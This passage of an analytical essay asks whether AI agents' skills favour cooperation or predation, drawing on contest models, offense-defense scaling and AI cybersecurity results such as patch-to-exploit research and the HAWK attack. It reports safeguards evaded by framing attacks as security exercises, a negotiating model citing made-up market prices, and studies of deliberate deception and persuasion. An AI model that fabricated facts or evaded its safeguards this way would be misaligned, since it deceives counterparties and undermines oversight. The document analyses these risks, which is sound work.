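These break-even points assume that the skill does not change how often people prey on one another, but a skill that makes predation more profitable may attract more predators. Suppose that, without the skill, a cooperative encounter creates 10, a predatory one costs the victim 10, and 20 of every 100 encounters are predatory. Leaving out the predators' gains, the total is 800 − 200 = 600. Now suppose the skill raises the value of a cooperative encounter to 16 and the loss to a victim who lacks the skill to 22. If no victims have the skill and the mix of encounters stays the same, the total rises to 80 × 16 − 20 × 22 = 840. If the higher profits turn another ten encounters predatory, the total falls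 to 70 × 16 − 30 × 22 = 460. People are then worse off than without the skill, even though only 30 percent of encounters are predatory, which is below the one-third threshold.

Whether a skill does more good than harm therefore depends on the mix of encounters, who holds the skill and whose gains count. Evaluators can't determine any of these by testing what an agent can do with the skill. Whose gains count is partly a moral question, and Miceli adds that even the labels "offender" and "victim" depend on what rights the parties had to begin with. For example, whether an agent exploits a seller by inferring the lowest price the seller would accept depends partly on whether sellers are entitled to keep that price secret.

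### Do gains in coercive skill cancel out?

An argument by Dafoe and colleagues would make the mix of encounters less important. They compare coercive skill to skill at chess, where neither player gains much advantage if both train. Gains in cooperative skill, by contrast, add up and may reinforce one another, because people benefit when their partners cooperate well and so have a reason to help those partners learn. If this is right, widespread progress in a dual-use skill would bring most of the benefits of cooperation and little of the harm of coercion.

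Skaperdas and Vaidya's contest function gives the argument some support. Suppose that parties A and B compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses its effort, a or b, to maximize its expected winnings minus that effort. A maximizes 100a / (a + b) − a, B maximizes 100b / (a + b) − b, and each chooses an effort of 25. If a new skill makes both parties' efforts twice as effective, A's chance of winning becomes 2a / (2a + 2b), which is the same as before, so each still chooses 25 and wins half the time. The same skill would double what two partners produce if their output were √(ab).

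However, this result holds only if both sides acquire the skill, and recent experiments suggest that an uneven spread matters. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents traded real possessions on people's behalf. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes four parallel markets. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People with the stronger model got objectively better outcomes, and The Decoder reports that those with the weaker one did not notice. Such a gap could last, because people who don't notice a disadvantage have no reason to upgrade.

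*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulated haggling over prices, where one side's gain was the other's loss. Alibaba's larger Qwen models got better deals than its smaller ones, both as buyers and as sellers. The choice of model mattered more for the seller than for the buyer, so equal upgrades to both might still move prices in the sellers' favor.

Liang and Xu found a less consistent pattern when top models from different companies bargained. Alibaba's model kept only 27 percent of the surplus as a seller, even though it was highly capable. Differences in general capability therefore don't reliably predict which agent will take more, and a market of equally capable agents could still divide the gains unequally.

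Even when everyone has a skill, its effects cancel only if it helps people resist as much as it helps others take. Chess skill has this property because players use the same understanding to attack and to defend. Bargaining skill may have some of it too, since Liang and Xu's strongest models almost never accepted a contract that would lose money. Skill at writing convincing fake invoices probably doesn't, because knowing how to write one does not give a company the time or the records to check every invoice it receives. In the worked example, victims who had the skill still lost 6 more than if nobody had it.

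Dafoe and colleagues say that their argument applies best to coercion that transfers wealth without destroying it. But such a transfer can still be wasteful. Posner gives the example of theft. Society as a whole may lose nothing when money passes from a victim to a thief, but the opportunity to steal leads some people to spend time stealing and others to spend money on protection. In the contest over a prize of 100, the parties together spend 50 trying to win it.

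A shared skill can increase this waste even if it gives neither side an advantage. Skaperdas and Vaidya also describe contests in which A wins with probability aᵐ / (aᵐ + bᵐ), where a higher m means that effort is more decisive. For a prize of 100, each side does best by spending 25 times m. If a skill raises m from 0.5 to 1, each side's spending rises from 12.5 to 25, although each still wins half the time. AI agents that are better at finding and presenting evidence might have this effect on lawsuits if they made the side that prepared more much more likely to win.

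Dafoe and colleagues rely on deterrence in their argument about destructive skills. They point out that nuclear weapons have not made the world more destructive, because leaders who have them have been much less aggressive toward one another. Deterrence works only if the victim can identify the attacker and retaliate against something the attacker values. Nuclear powers are few and watch one another closely, but an AI agent that commits an anonymous fraud and then shuts down may leave the victim with no one to punish.

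Successful deterrence is also expensive. Skaperdas and Vaidya count arming as a form of conflict even if nobody fights, and they cite an estimate that the world spent over $2 trillion on its armed forces in 2023, or about 2.3 percent of world output. Not all of that pays for deterrence, and some funds actual wars, but it shows how much the ability to resist and retaliate can cost. In the model by Trager and his coauthors, keeping the peace takes more arms as attacking gets easier, so the cost can rise well before deterrence fails.

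Rivals can also become more dangerous to everyone else while staying evenly matched. Hammond and colleagues warn that when agents repeatedly exploit one another's weaknesses, they force one another to fix those weaknesses and acquire new capabilities. For example, two trading agents might learn to manipulate each other equally well, so neither gains an advantage, but a person who later dealt with either would face a much better manipulator than before.

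Unlike cooperators, who have a reason to teach one another, swindlers have no reason to teach potential victims how the swindle works. Purely coercive skills should therefore spread less evenly than cooperative ones. This is a further difficulty for the argument, which depends on both kinds spreading evenly. If the same skill serves both purposes, cooperators may spread it widely, but they will also teach some people who intend to misuse it.

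The cancellation argument is most convincing when most people can get a good agent, and for skills such as ordinary bargaining, which seem to help people protect what they have as well as take from others. It is much less convincing for skills that only a few agents have, or that cause serious harm before anyone can trace it.

### The risk of circular reasoning

Calling a skill cooperation-biased whenever agents cooperate more after acquiring it would be simpler, but circular. In a survey, Levy warned offense-defense theorists against this kind of tautology. If scholars say that offense had the advantage in some period because states attacked one another, they can't then use that advantage to explain the attacks. Similarly, if "this skill favors cooperation" means only that cooperation followed, the statement does not explain the cooperation or give any reason to expect it elsewhere.

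The outcome of an interaction can also mislead researchers about the skills behind it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) tested language models in negotiations over several issues. The models could mostly infer what the other side wanted, but they did not use this knowledge to coordinate their concessions over several turns. Opening offers and a tendency to accommodate the other side influenced the results more. A researcher who saw only the final deals might have concluded that the models did not understand each other.

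An agent's instructions can matter more than its skill. Liang and Xu told each agent how costly delay was, and this setting accounted for 90 percent of the variation their design could explain in how the parties divided the surplus. An agent that starts to leave more for others may have the same skills as before but a prompt that tells it delay is more costly.

To avoid circular reasoning, researchers have to measure a skill separately from its results. They then have to vary the skill while keeping the agents' incentives the same, and record what happens in both cooperative and predatory encounters. Project Deal did part of this by assigning the stronger model at random, so shrewder people choosing better agents can't explain the better deals. But Opus and Haiku differ in many skills, so the experiment could not show whether the stronger agents did better because they understood the other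 side, argued more persuasively or made fewer mistakes.

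## Why a balance changes with investment, access and time

Even an experiment that isolated one skill would measure its effects only for the agents that took part, at the ability they had at the time. The result could change if every agent became twice as good, or if the skill became available to different people or at an earlier time. Cybersecurity offers evidence on all of these possibilities. Software attackers and defenders both start by looking for flaws, so finding flaws is a highly dual-use skill.

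### More soldiers on the same front

When both sides invest more, the added investment can favor offense at first and defense later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call OD-scaling. They use two simple models to show how it arises.

In one model of a ground invasion, the defender can't predict where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly along the front, while the attacker masses troops at a few points. The attacker needs superior numbers at those points, three to one by an old rule of thumb, because defenders can fight from cover. But past a certain number, soldiers massed in one place get in one another's way and become an easy target for artillery.

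Suppose the front has ten mountain passes, each with room for 1,000 soldiers from each side, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender at a pass. The ten points and the two-to-one ratio come from Garfinkel and Dafoe's illustration.

| Size of each army | Defenders at each pass | Passes attacked | Soldiers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
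| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

The two armies are equal in every row, so the outcome changes because of their size rather than the ratio between them. When both armies are small, the passes are thinly guarded, and a larger attacking force can push more soldiers through the gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this gap exploitation. As the armies keep growing, the attacker runs out of room to outnumber the defender at any one pass, until 500 defenders there can stop the largest force that fits. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this defensive saturation.

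The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate both effects. Allied deception made the Germans guard many possible landing sites, so the Allies landed with far superior numbers, but congestion on one beach still caused them trouble. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that with much larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have defended every site they thought plausible. Nobody can test that, but a 1991 model of ground combat by Stephen Biddle and others, with several dozen parameters, predicts the same pattern. This suggests the result doesn't come from the simplifications in the example.

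### The search for unknown flaws

The other model concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that the program's makers and users don't know about. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, and chance determines which ones. The defender has found a share D/N of all the flaws and so, on average, the same share of the attacker's. It fixes those. The attacker can expect to have

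A × (1 − D/N)

flaws left to use. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can still use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | about 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

At the lowest level, the defender removes only one of the ten flaws the attacker has found. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued on similar grounds that defenders gain little by searching, because attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws. In the model, his conclusion holds when both sides search little, but not once they have found most of the flaws.

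Defenders in the later rows are less safe than "favors defense" suggests. When attacker and defender search equally hard, a defender who finds 90 flaws is no safer than one who finds 10. If one flaw is enough for an attack, the defender needs to find nearly all of them.

Better tools count as investment in this model. If AI doubles the number of flaws that each side finds per dollar, it has the same effect as doubling both budgets. But AI may also change which flaws they find. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that two sides with highly optimized tools may tend to discover the same flaws, which helps the defender. If each side finds 50 flaws and 40 of them are the same, the attacker has 10 that the defender missed, compared with 25 if only 25 were the same. They therefore consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. In the long run, they expect it to favor defense if tools can find a large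 majority of flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

### Missiles and drones

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce OD-scaling. First, a defender who fully covers a point must be able to stop nearly any attack there. Second, with enough investment, the defender must be able to fully cover every point. Third, at some lower level of investment, the attacker must be able to reach a point that the defender has covered much less well. Fourth, the attack as a whole must achieve something if it succeeds at any point, and fail otherwise.

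They expect missile defense to fail the requirement that the defender can cover every point. Suppose a warship fires D interceptors at A incoming missiles, dividing them evenly. If each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and each surviving missile hits the ship with probability Q, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

With P at 80 percent, Q at 50 percent and two interceptors for each missile, 4 percent of the missiles get past the interceptors. An attack by 50 missiles against 100 interceptors produces one hit on average, and an attack by 500 against 1,000 produces ten. Growth keeps favoring the attacker because the share that gets through stays the same while the number of missiles rises.

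The defender could end this only by filling the air with so many interceptors that they blocked every path to the ship, but the interceptors would probably collide with or destroy one another long before then. Drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and engage several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider saturation by drones plausible but far from certain.

### Can defenders find enough flaws?

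The software model assumes that the number of flaws is limited. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, calls the supply of flaws in sufficiently complex software "effectively inexhaustible", at least given how people currently write programs. If that is right, saturation is far off. In a program with 100,000 flaws, two sides that each found 1,000 would have only about ten in common, leaving the attacker with about 990 that the defender hadn't found.

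Withers concludes that AI had on balance helped defenders up to September 2025. Intruders can move through a network faster than people can read the alerts, but automated defenses can respond just as fast and monitor far more activity than human analysts could. The evidence was stronger for the machine learning long used in ordinary security products than for newer language models, where it was mixed. Microsoft reported that its AI assistant made security staff faster and more accurate, while a US government pilot study in 2024 found that AI tools for detecting flaws sometimes brought negligible gains.

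Withers gives three reasons why the advantage might shift to attackers. The first is the cost of running the best models. If a thorough search of one component costs $1,000, a company with 10,000 components has to spend $10 million, but an attacker who picks ten of them spends $10,000. The second is that AI could carry out every stage of an attack. Sophisticated attacks have taken months to prepare, which made them hard to coordinate with a military campaign, and full automation could remove that delay. The third is that AI can be unreliable. An attacker who doesn't care about bystanders loses little when a tool malfunctions, but a hospital may lose a great deal if its defensive software shuts down the wrong machine.

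Withers gives these forecasts more space than the case for defense because of what is at stake, but doesn't claim that the evidence for them is stronger. Later results support the premise of the cost argument. In a 2026 study by Lyptus Research, which The Decoder describes, a bigger computing budget allowed the same OpenAI model to handle attack tasks that would take a human expert 10.5 hours, up from 3.1. The conclusion doesn't follow for all software, though, because some defenders can spread the cost across many users. If the maker of a browser with 200 million users spends $500,000 on a search, the search costs a quarter of a cent per user. A volunteer who maintains a little-known program has nobody to share the cost with.

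Defenders have since found far more flaws than they could in 2025. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month through 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to the programmer Simon Willison. One Firefox release fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had identified, according to a Mozilla announcement quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026).

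Those counts show that D has risen, but not how large N is. The overlap between separate searches would be more informative. If two teams working independently each found 100 flaws and had 20 in common, each would have found about a fifth of the total, which suggests around 500 flaws. If they had 90 in common, the total would be about 111 and saturation would be close. Teams that use the same AI model would overlap more for that reason alone, so the estimate of how many flaws remained would be too low.

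### Finding, exploiting and repairing

The research group Epoch AI points out that an attack requires two separate abilities, finding a flaw and building an exploit, which is a program that uses the flaw. The distinction matters for a rating because finding flaws, which defenders also do, can advance at a different speed from building exploits, which is purely offensive. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8 percent. On a test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent.

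Defenders have to repair the flaw and get the repair to users. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, a published repair shows attackers where to look, and they can strike during what experts call the patch gap, the time before users install the repair.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and up to 48 hours to turn them into attacks. It built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, for about $1,000 in computing costs each. If someone opened a web page containing one of these attacks, the attacker could have accessed files on their computer. The researchers had first spent over $100,000 on preparation and testing, so about $1,000 is what an attacker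 would pay per attack after solving the setup problems.

Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about another $100,000 had been spent. Ament and colleagues warn that attacks using better instructions or a stronger model might succeed, and they make no claim about whether open models favor offense or defense overall.

To attack the most recent versions of Firefox, the model also had to combine a flaw from a published fix with an unpublished one to get past the browser's other protections. Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw on October 27, after the researchers reported it. Layered protections help the defender well before saturation. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of finding a usable flaw in each of two independent layers, the chance of getting through both is 9 percent.

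Keeping a program's source code private doesn't close the gap either. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had turned 8 of 18 Firefox fixes into working exploits and built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose code isn't public. The slowest Windows exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Organizations often need much longer to install a fix, because they test it for crashes first and may have to take systems offline.

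Defenders could respond by installing repairs faster, but rushed repairs can cause failures of their own. In November 2026, a classified network at the US National Security Agency went down. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed repairs that followed an alert about PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped find the flaws in PHP. Some systems did not come back up after the repairs. The agency mentioned only routine maintenance, and Microsoft, which had an outage the same month, said that AI had not caused it. This is one official's account of one failure, but it is the sort of failure to expect when people compress weeks of testing into days.

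Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the same reporters that AI is not quite as good at fixing problems as at exploiting them. If so, attackers gain more than defenders when both have the same model. Mozilla's record shows that a well-staffed organization can keep up for a time, but it is little evidence of how organizations that can barely install the fixes they already receive would do.

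### The HAWK case

A flaw is much easier to repair if someone finds it before anyone depends on the product. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, and was intended to resist future quantum computers. In May 2026 it became one of nine candidates in the third round of a US standards competition (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). By then, experts had examined it for two years.

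Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Earlier research had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics, and the model found one. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one dismissed the key idea before another showed how to use it. The researcher who supervised them was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped manage the project.

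The attack reduced the estimated work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's program could recover a key in under four hours on a large server. Larger versions remained impractical to break. Doubling the key size would have restored the original security but removed much of HAWK's appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on July 28, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

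HAWK wasn't yet in use, so no user had to install anything. The model used a purely attacking skill, and this kept a weak scheme from becoming a standard. If the discovery had come after governments and companies adopted HAWK, they would have had to replace it in every product that relied on it, and anyone still using small keys would have been exposed in the meantime.

The discovery was protective because of its timing and because Anthropic disclosed it to people who had strong reasons to act and an official process for withdrawing HAWK from the competition. A criminal or an intelligence agency that found the symmetry first could have kept quiet and hoped that HAWK would win. A rating of "skill at breaking signature schemes" would therefore have to assume something about who uses the skill and when.

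Anthropic chose to report a success, so we can't use the case to estimate how often such searches protect people. Anyone could also check the attack by running it, an advantage that other discoveries lack. In the same project, the model took about a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct. Where people have to confirm each finding before they act on it, faster discovery adds to the findings waiting to be checked.

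### How long a head start lasts

Developers can try to reproduce the favorable timing of the HAWK case by giving defenders a new model first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those organizations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

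Defenders lose their head start when attackers get a comparable model. Open-weight models set the clearest limit on how long it lasts, because anyone can download and run them without the developer's supervision. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for earlier open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

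Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in September that models as capable as Mythos Preview were now available to attackers. Barry's figure suggests that the head start was not quite over, because it puts GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the best closed models from around the start of the year, before Mythos Preview appeared. Both claims can be true if GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding flaws but not at exploiting them, as the scores against Mythos 5 suggest.

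The head start of six or seven months is closer to an upper limit than to a guarantee, because some attackers don't wait for open models. In May 2026, Google confirmed the first known case of a criminal using AI to find a zero-day and attack with it, and The Next Web reports that the criminal used a frontier model. Defenders also have to repair flaws, not just find them, within the head start. Suppose they find a flaw in the first month, the maker takes two months to fix it, and hospitals take another six to install the fix. If attackers catch up after six and a half months, those hospitals are exposed for two and a half months.

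The developer of an open model can also give defenders a head start, though a shorter one. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough time to ship an urgent browser update but not to repair most older systems.

*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) lists six factors that affect whether an AI system mainly threatens or protects society. The range and depth of the system's abilities make up only one factor. The others are who has access, how easily people can adapt the system, how the developer releases it, what safeguards it has, and the social and legal setting.

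Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 can both find serious flaws, but they differ in access and safeguards, so the list needs more than capability. Anthropic could choose who used Mythos Preview and withdraw permission, while anyone with suitable hardware can run and retrain GLM-5.3. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues, whose employer sells a competing product, got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Ament and colleagues, who have no such interest, met no refusals when they presented their attacks as a security exercise.

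Corsi and colleagues derived their factors from known examples and did not weight them, so the list alone doesn't show whether a given release helps defenders. For instance, restricting access keeps a tool away from criminals, but also from the volunteer whose program needs checking. Corsi and colleagues also suggest that offensive uses are often easier to develop, because an attacker can exploit one weakness without the coordination that defense requires. The HAWK case shows that this advantage depends on the stage, since an attacker has nothing to exploit before deployment.

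### What carries over to social skills

According to Withers, experts broadly agree that, as of 2025, AI had helped attackers most in social engineering, meaning attacks that deceive people into giving access or money. For example, language models removed the spelling mistakes that used to fill fraudulent emails. AI may have helped most here because people's weaknesses are harder to fix than software's, or simply because language models became good at writing before they became good at hacking. Social engineering may no longer rank first after the advances of 2026, so the 2025 view is weak evidence that manipulation will keep favoring attackers.

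Garfinkel and Dafoe leave social engineering to future work, but their conditions suggest where their result might apply to it. Something like saturation could plausibly occur when a deception depends on a limited number of checkable facts. Suppose there are 20 facts about a used car that a seller's agent might lie about, and the buyer's agent checks some of them without knowing which are false. If the seller's agent lies about five and the buyer's agent checks five, 3.75 lies survive on average. If both numbers rise to ten, five survive on average. If the buyer's agent can check all 20, none do. This is the same math as the software model, and it holds only if accurate records exist for every fact.

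A defender can also put checks on the actions a manipulator wants, whatever story comes with the request. Criminals who imitate a chief executive's voice by phone can invent endless reasons for an urgent payment, but there are only so many ways to move money out of a company. A company that makes employees call back on a known number before every large transfer does not have to anticipate the reasons.

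Saturation has no known counterpart in manipulation that works through a person's fears, loyalties or loneliness. Nobody has a list of all the appeals that might work on someone, and knowing about an appeal doesn't reliably stop it from working. People who know that a salesperson is flattering them may still enjoy it and buy. This kind of manipulation therefore doesn't meet the condition that full coverage of a point stops an attack there, so growing skill on both sides might keep favoring the manipulator, as it favors the attacker in missile defense, though no measurement yet shows this.

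Understanding a threat can make it harder to defend against. A gang's threat to burn down a shop works better once the shopkeeper fully understands that the gang will do it, whereas a company that knows about a flaw in its software can fix it.

AI agents fall somewhere between programs and people. If a developer learns that a certain kind of message makes its purchasing agent overpay, it can retrain the agent and update every copy, which no one can do for human buyers. Until then, the same message works on every copy, while a trick that fools one person may fail on another. It is also harder to confirm a repair to an agent than a patch to a program, because an agent that resists the manipulative messages in a test may still give in to the same pressure in different words.

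Fixing an agent's social weaknesses can also do damage, as hurried patches can. A buyer's agent that refuses every offer avoids swindlers but is useless to its owner. If retraining makes an agent catch 9 of 10 swindles but also reject 30 of 90 honest deals, its owner may be worse off than before.

Early access therefore helps most where defenders can use it to make lasting improvements. A developer could use a highly manipulative model to test its own negotiating agent before release, as Anthropic tested HAWK before anyone relied on it. A bank could use the same model to find and fix weak points in its payment rules, and the new rules would still protect its customers after criminals had a similar model. A person who spent six months learning what such a model could do would be better informed, but might be just as easy to frighten.

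## The classification problem in four cooperative capabilities

The delegates at Geneva could not sort weapons as offensive or defensive because a weapon's effect depended on how armies used it, what else they owned, what the enemy had, where they fought and what leaders believed. Cooperative capabilities raise the same difficulties, though not all to the same degree. Dafoe and colleagues tentatively suggest that three of them favor cooperation: cheap talk, contracts that every party must accept, and tools that help people show they are honest. They make no such suggestion about understanding others, which is harder to classify.

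### Understanding others' beliefs and aims

Negotiators who misread each other miss agreements that would benefit both. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens to language models. In each of 160 negotiations over a job offer or a supply contract, two models had to settle five issues, and each had a private table showing how many points every outcome was worth to it. Two issues mattered much more to one side than to the other, so the models could gain by trading concessions. On another issue, both sides wanted the same outcome and only had to notice that they agreed.

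The models reached agreement in 96.2 percent of the negotiations, but the average deal lost 20.5 percent of the value that the two sides could have created. In 76.6 percent of deals, the models missed the outcome that both sides wanted on one issue. Choosing randomly among the deals acceptable to both sides would have done about as well on that issue.

Li and colleagues then had a model read each transcript from one negotiator's position and name the other side's top priority. It was right 51.2 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. When the model instead read the transcripts as an outsider with its own interests, it was right 66.6 percent of the time if those interests matched those of the negotiator it was judging, and 51.6 percent if they conflicted. A model that projects its own preferences this way does worse with partners whose priorities differ from its own, who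 are the partners it could gain most from trading with.

It is unclear whether better understanding leads to better deals, which weakens the case for calling this skill cooperation-biased. Where understanding was above the median, 26.7 percent of deals captured the shared interest, compared with 18.8 percent of the rest. But the two groups lost almost the same share of the available value, 20.0 and 21.3 percent. Li and colleagues measured understanding after the negotiations and did not vary it, so something else may explain even the first difference.

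In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model separately for each of four bargaining games. One version learned only to imitate good moves. Another also learned to imitate GPT-5.2's written reasoning about what the other side wanted and how it would respond.

| Game | Trained on moves only | Also trained to reason about the other side | Gain |
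|---|---|---|---|
| Haggling over a price | 0.445 | 0.552 | 0.107 |
| Agreeing on a job offer with five issues | 0.482 | 0.522 | 0.040 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.492 | 0.512 | 0.020 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.580 | 0.596 | 0.016 |

Each score runs from 0 to 1 and measures only the trained model's own result. In the price game, the two sides' scores add up to 1 for any price within the bargaining range, so the model gained only what the other side lost, unless it also reached agreement more often. The other three games allow trades that help both sides, but the model gained less in them. The scores in those games don't show how the other side did. The gains aren't strictly comparable because the games use different scales, but they don't suggest that understanding mainly helps agents create value.

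When Hua and colleagues used other methods to train the model for price bargaining, it went beyond hard bargaining and sometimes cited made-up market prices.

They also found that better results correlated with accuracy at predicting the other side's next move, but hardly at all with accuracy at inferring what the other side wanted. This fits the finding in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that models often fail to use information they have about a partner's preferences. "Understanding" may therefore be at least two skills: inferring what people want, which helps an agent find a trade, and predicting how they will react, which also helps it find out how far it can push them.

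Deliberate deception also depends on understanding, because an agent must grasp that others can hold false beliefs before it can create one on purpose, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The experiment in *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) relies on this. In a competitive game, an agent that does not model its rival's beliefs approaches the box with the reward, while one that does gives misleading signals about where the reward is. In a cooperative game, the agent that models beliefs uses the same skill to make its signals as clear as possible.

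*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a persuader gains from knowing another's mind. The persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target knows only some of the facts, and would choose a different proposal if it knew them all. To succeed, the persuader has to reveal some facts and hold back others.

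In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the best option given what it had heard. When the researchers told OpenAI's o3 model what the target knew and valued, o3 persuaded the target 65 percent of the time. When o3 had to find this out by asking, it succeeded 6 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for human persuaders. The researchers used the April 2025 version of o3, and newer models may be better at asking the right questions.

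Whether understanding others favors cooperation therefore depends on the situation. It is likely to help cooperation when the parties have something to trade and both know the relevant facts, but to help predators when one side controls what the other knows.

Withholding the skill of reasoning about other minds may not be practical. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) cites evidence that training language models to follow instructions also improves their performance on tests of this skill. It may be easier to limit what an agent can learn about a particular person. In the experiment with the program, o3 succeeded 65 percent of the time in one condition and 6 percent in the other, and only its information about the target differed.

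### Commitments by one party and by several

Contracts are multilateral commitments, which need the consent of several parties, whereas one party can make a unilateral commitment alone. A small game shows why consent might matter. In this invented story, two AI agents working for different companies bargain over a shipment, and each can either share it equally or insist on the larger part. If both share, each gets 0. If only one insists, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both insist, the deal collapses and each gets −10. The payoffs come from the game of Chicken in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems.

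Suppose first that neither agent can commit and nothing settles which of them should give way. In the equilibrium where both randomize, each insists 10 percent of the time. An agent facing such an opponent expects a payoff of −0.1 whether it shares (0.1 × (−1)) or insists (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10), so it can't gain by changing its strategy. Commitments change the results as follows.

| Commitment | Agent A | Agent B | Total |
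|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| A alone binds itself to insist | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Both sign a contract to share | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each binds itself to insist, without seeing the other do so | −10 | −10 | −20 |

The threat and the contract produce the same total welfare, so a rating based only on that total would score them equally. But A's threat leaves B 0.9 worse off than if nobody could commit, while the contract leaves B 0.1 better off. B would sign the contract to share but not one that gave A the larger part, so requiring B's signature blocks the threat and still allows cooperation.

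The last row shows the danger of a commitment race, in which each party hurries to bind itself before the other does. Suppose A is sure that B will commit to insist very soon. If A waits, it will have to give way and get −1. If A commits now, it gets 1, unless B commits at the same moment, in which case both get −10. If the chance of that is s, committing now has an expected payoff of 1 − 11s, which is better than −1 as long as s is below 2/11. A would therefore accept up to about an 18 percent risk of disaster to avoid being second.

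The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that AI agents, or the people who oversee them, may want to commit to threats as early as possible. Governments with vulnerable bombers face similar pressure to strike first in a crisis. A contract does not create such a race, because it binds nobody until the last party has signed.

However, consent protects only the people whose consent is required. Two firms that sell the same product are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because both would earn more if both kept their prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. A binding contract would let them form a cartel, just as it would let two states commit to an arms treaty. But the firms' inability to trust each other had protected their customers from high prices, and the contract doesn't require the customers' consent.

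Courts generally refuse to enforce cartel agreements, which may make contracts look safer than they are. Dafoe and colleagues point out that self-executing contracts and trusted hardware can make commitments binding without a central authority, so a cartel that used them would not need a court.

Every type of contract in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* relies on a language model as a judge. Developers could instruct such a judge to reject contracts that harm outsiders, but it would have to recognize the harm, and a cartel would have an incentive to use a different judge.

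A signature is also weak evidence of benefit if the signer was under threat. A shopkeeper who signs a contract to pay a gang for "protection" would rather pay than see the shop burn down, but the signature does not show that the shopkeeper is better off than if the gang had never come. Contracts therefore protect people less when one party can also make threats on its own.

Some unilateral commitments benefit others. A large firm that commits to a technical standard lets other companies build compatible products without fear that the standard will change. Unilateral commitments can also add up to a multilateral one. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which American states individually commit to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. Firms could fix prices in a similar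 way if each publicly promised to keep its price high as long as the others did.

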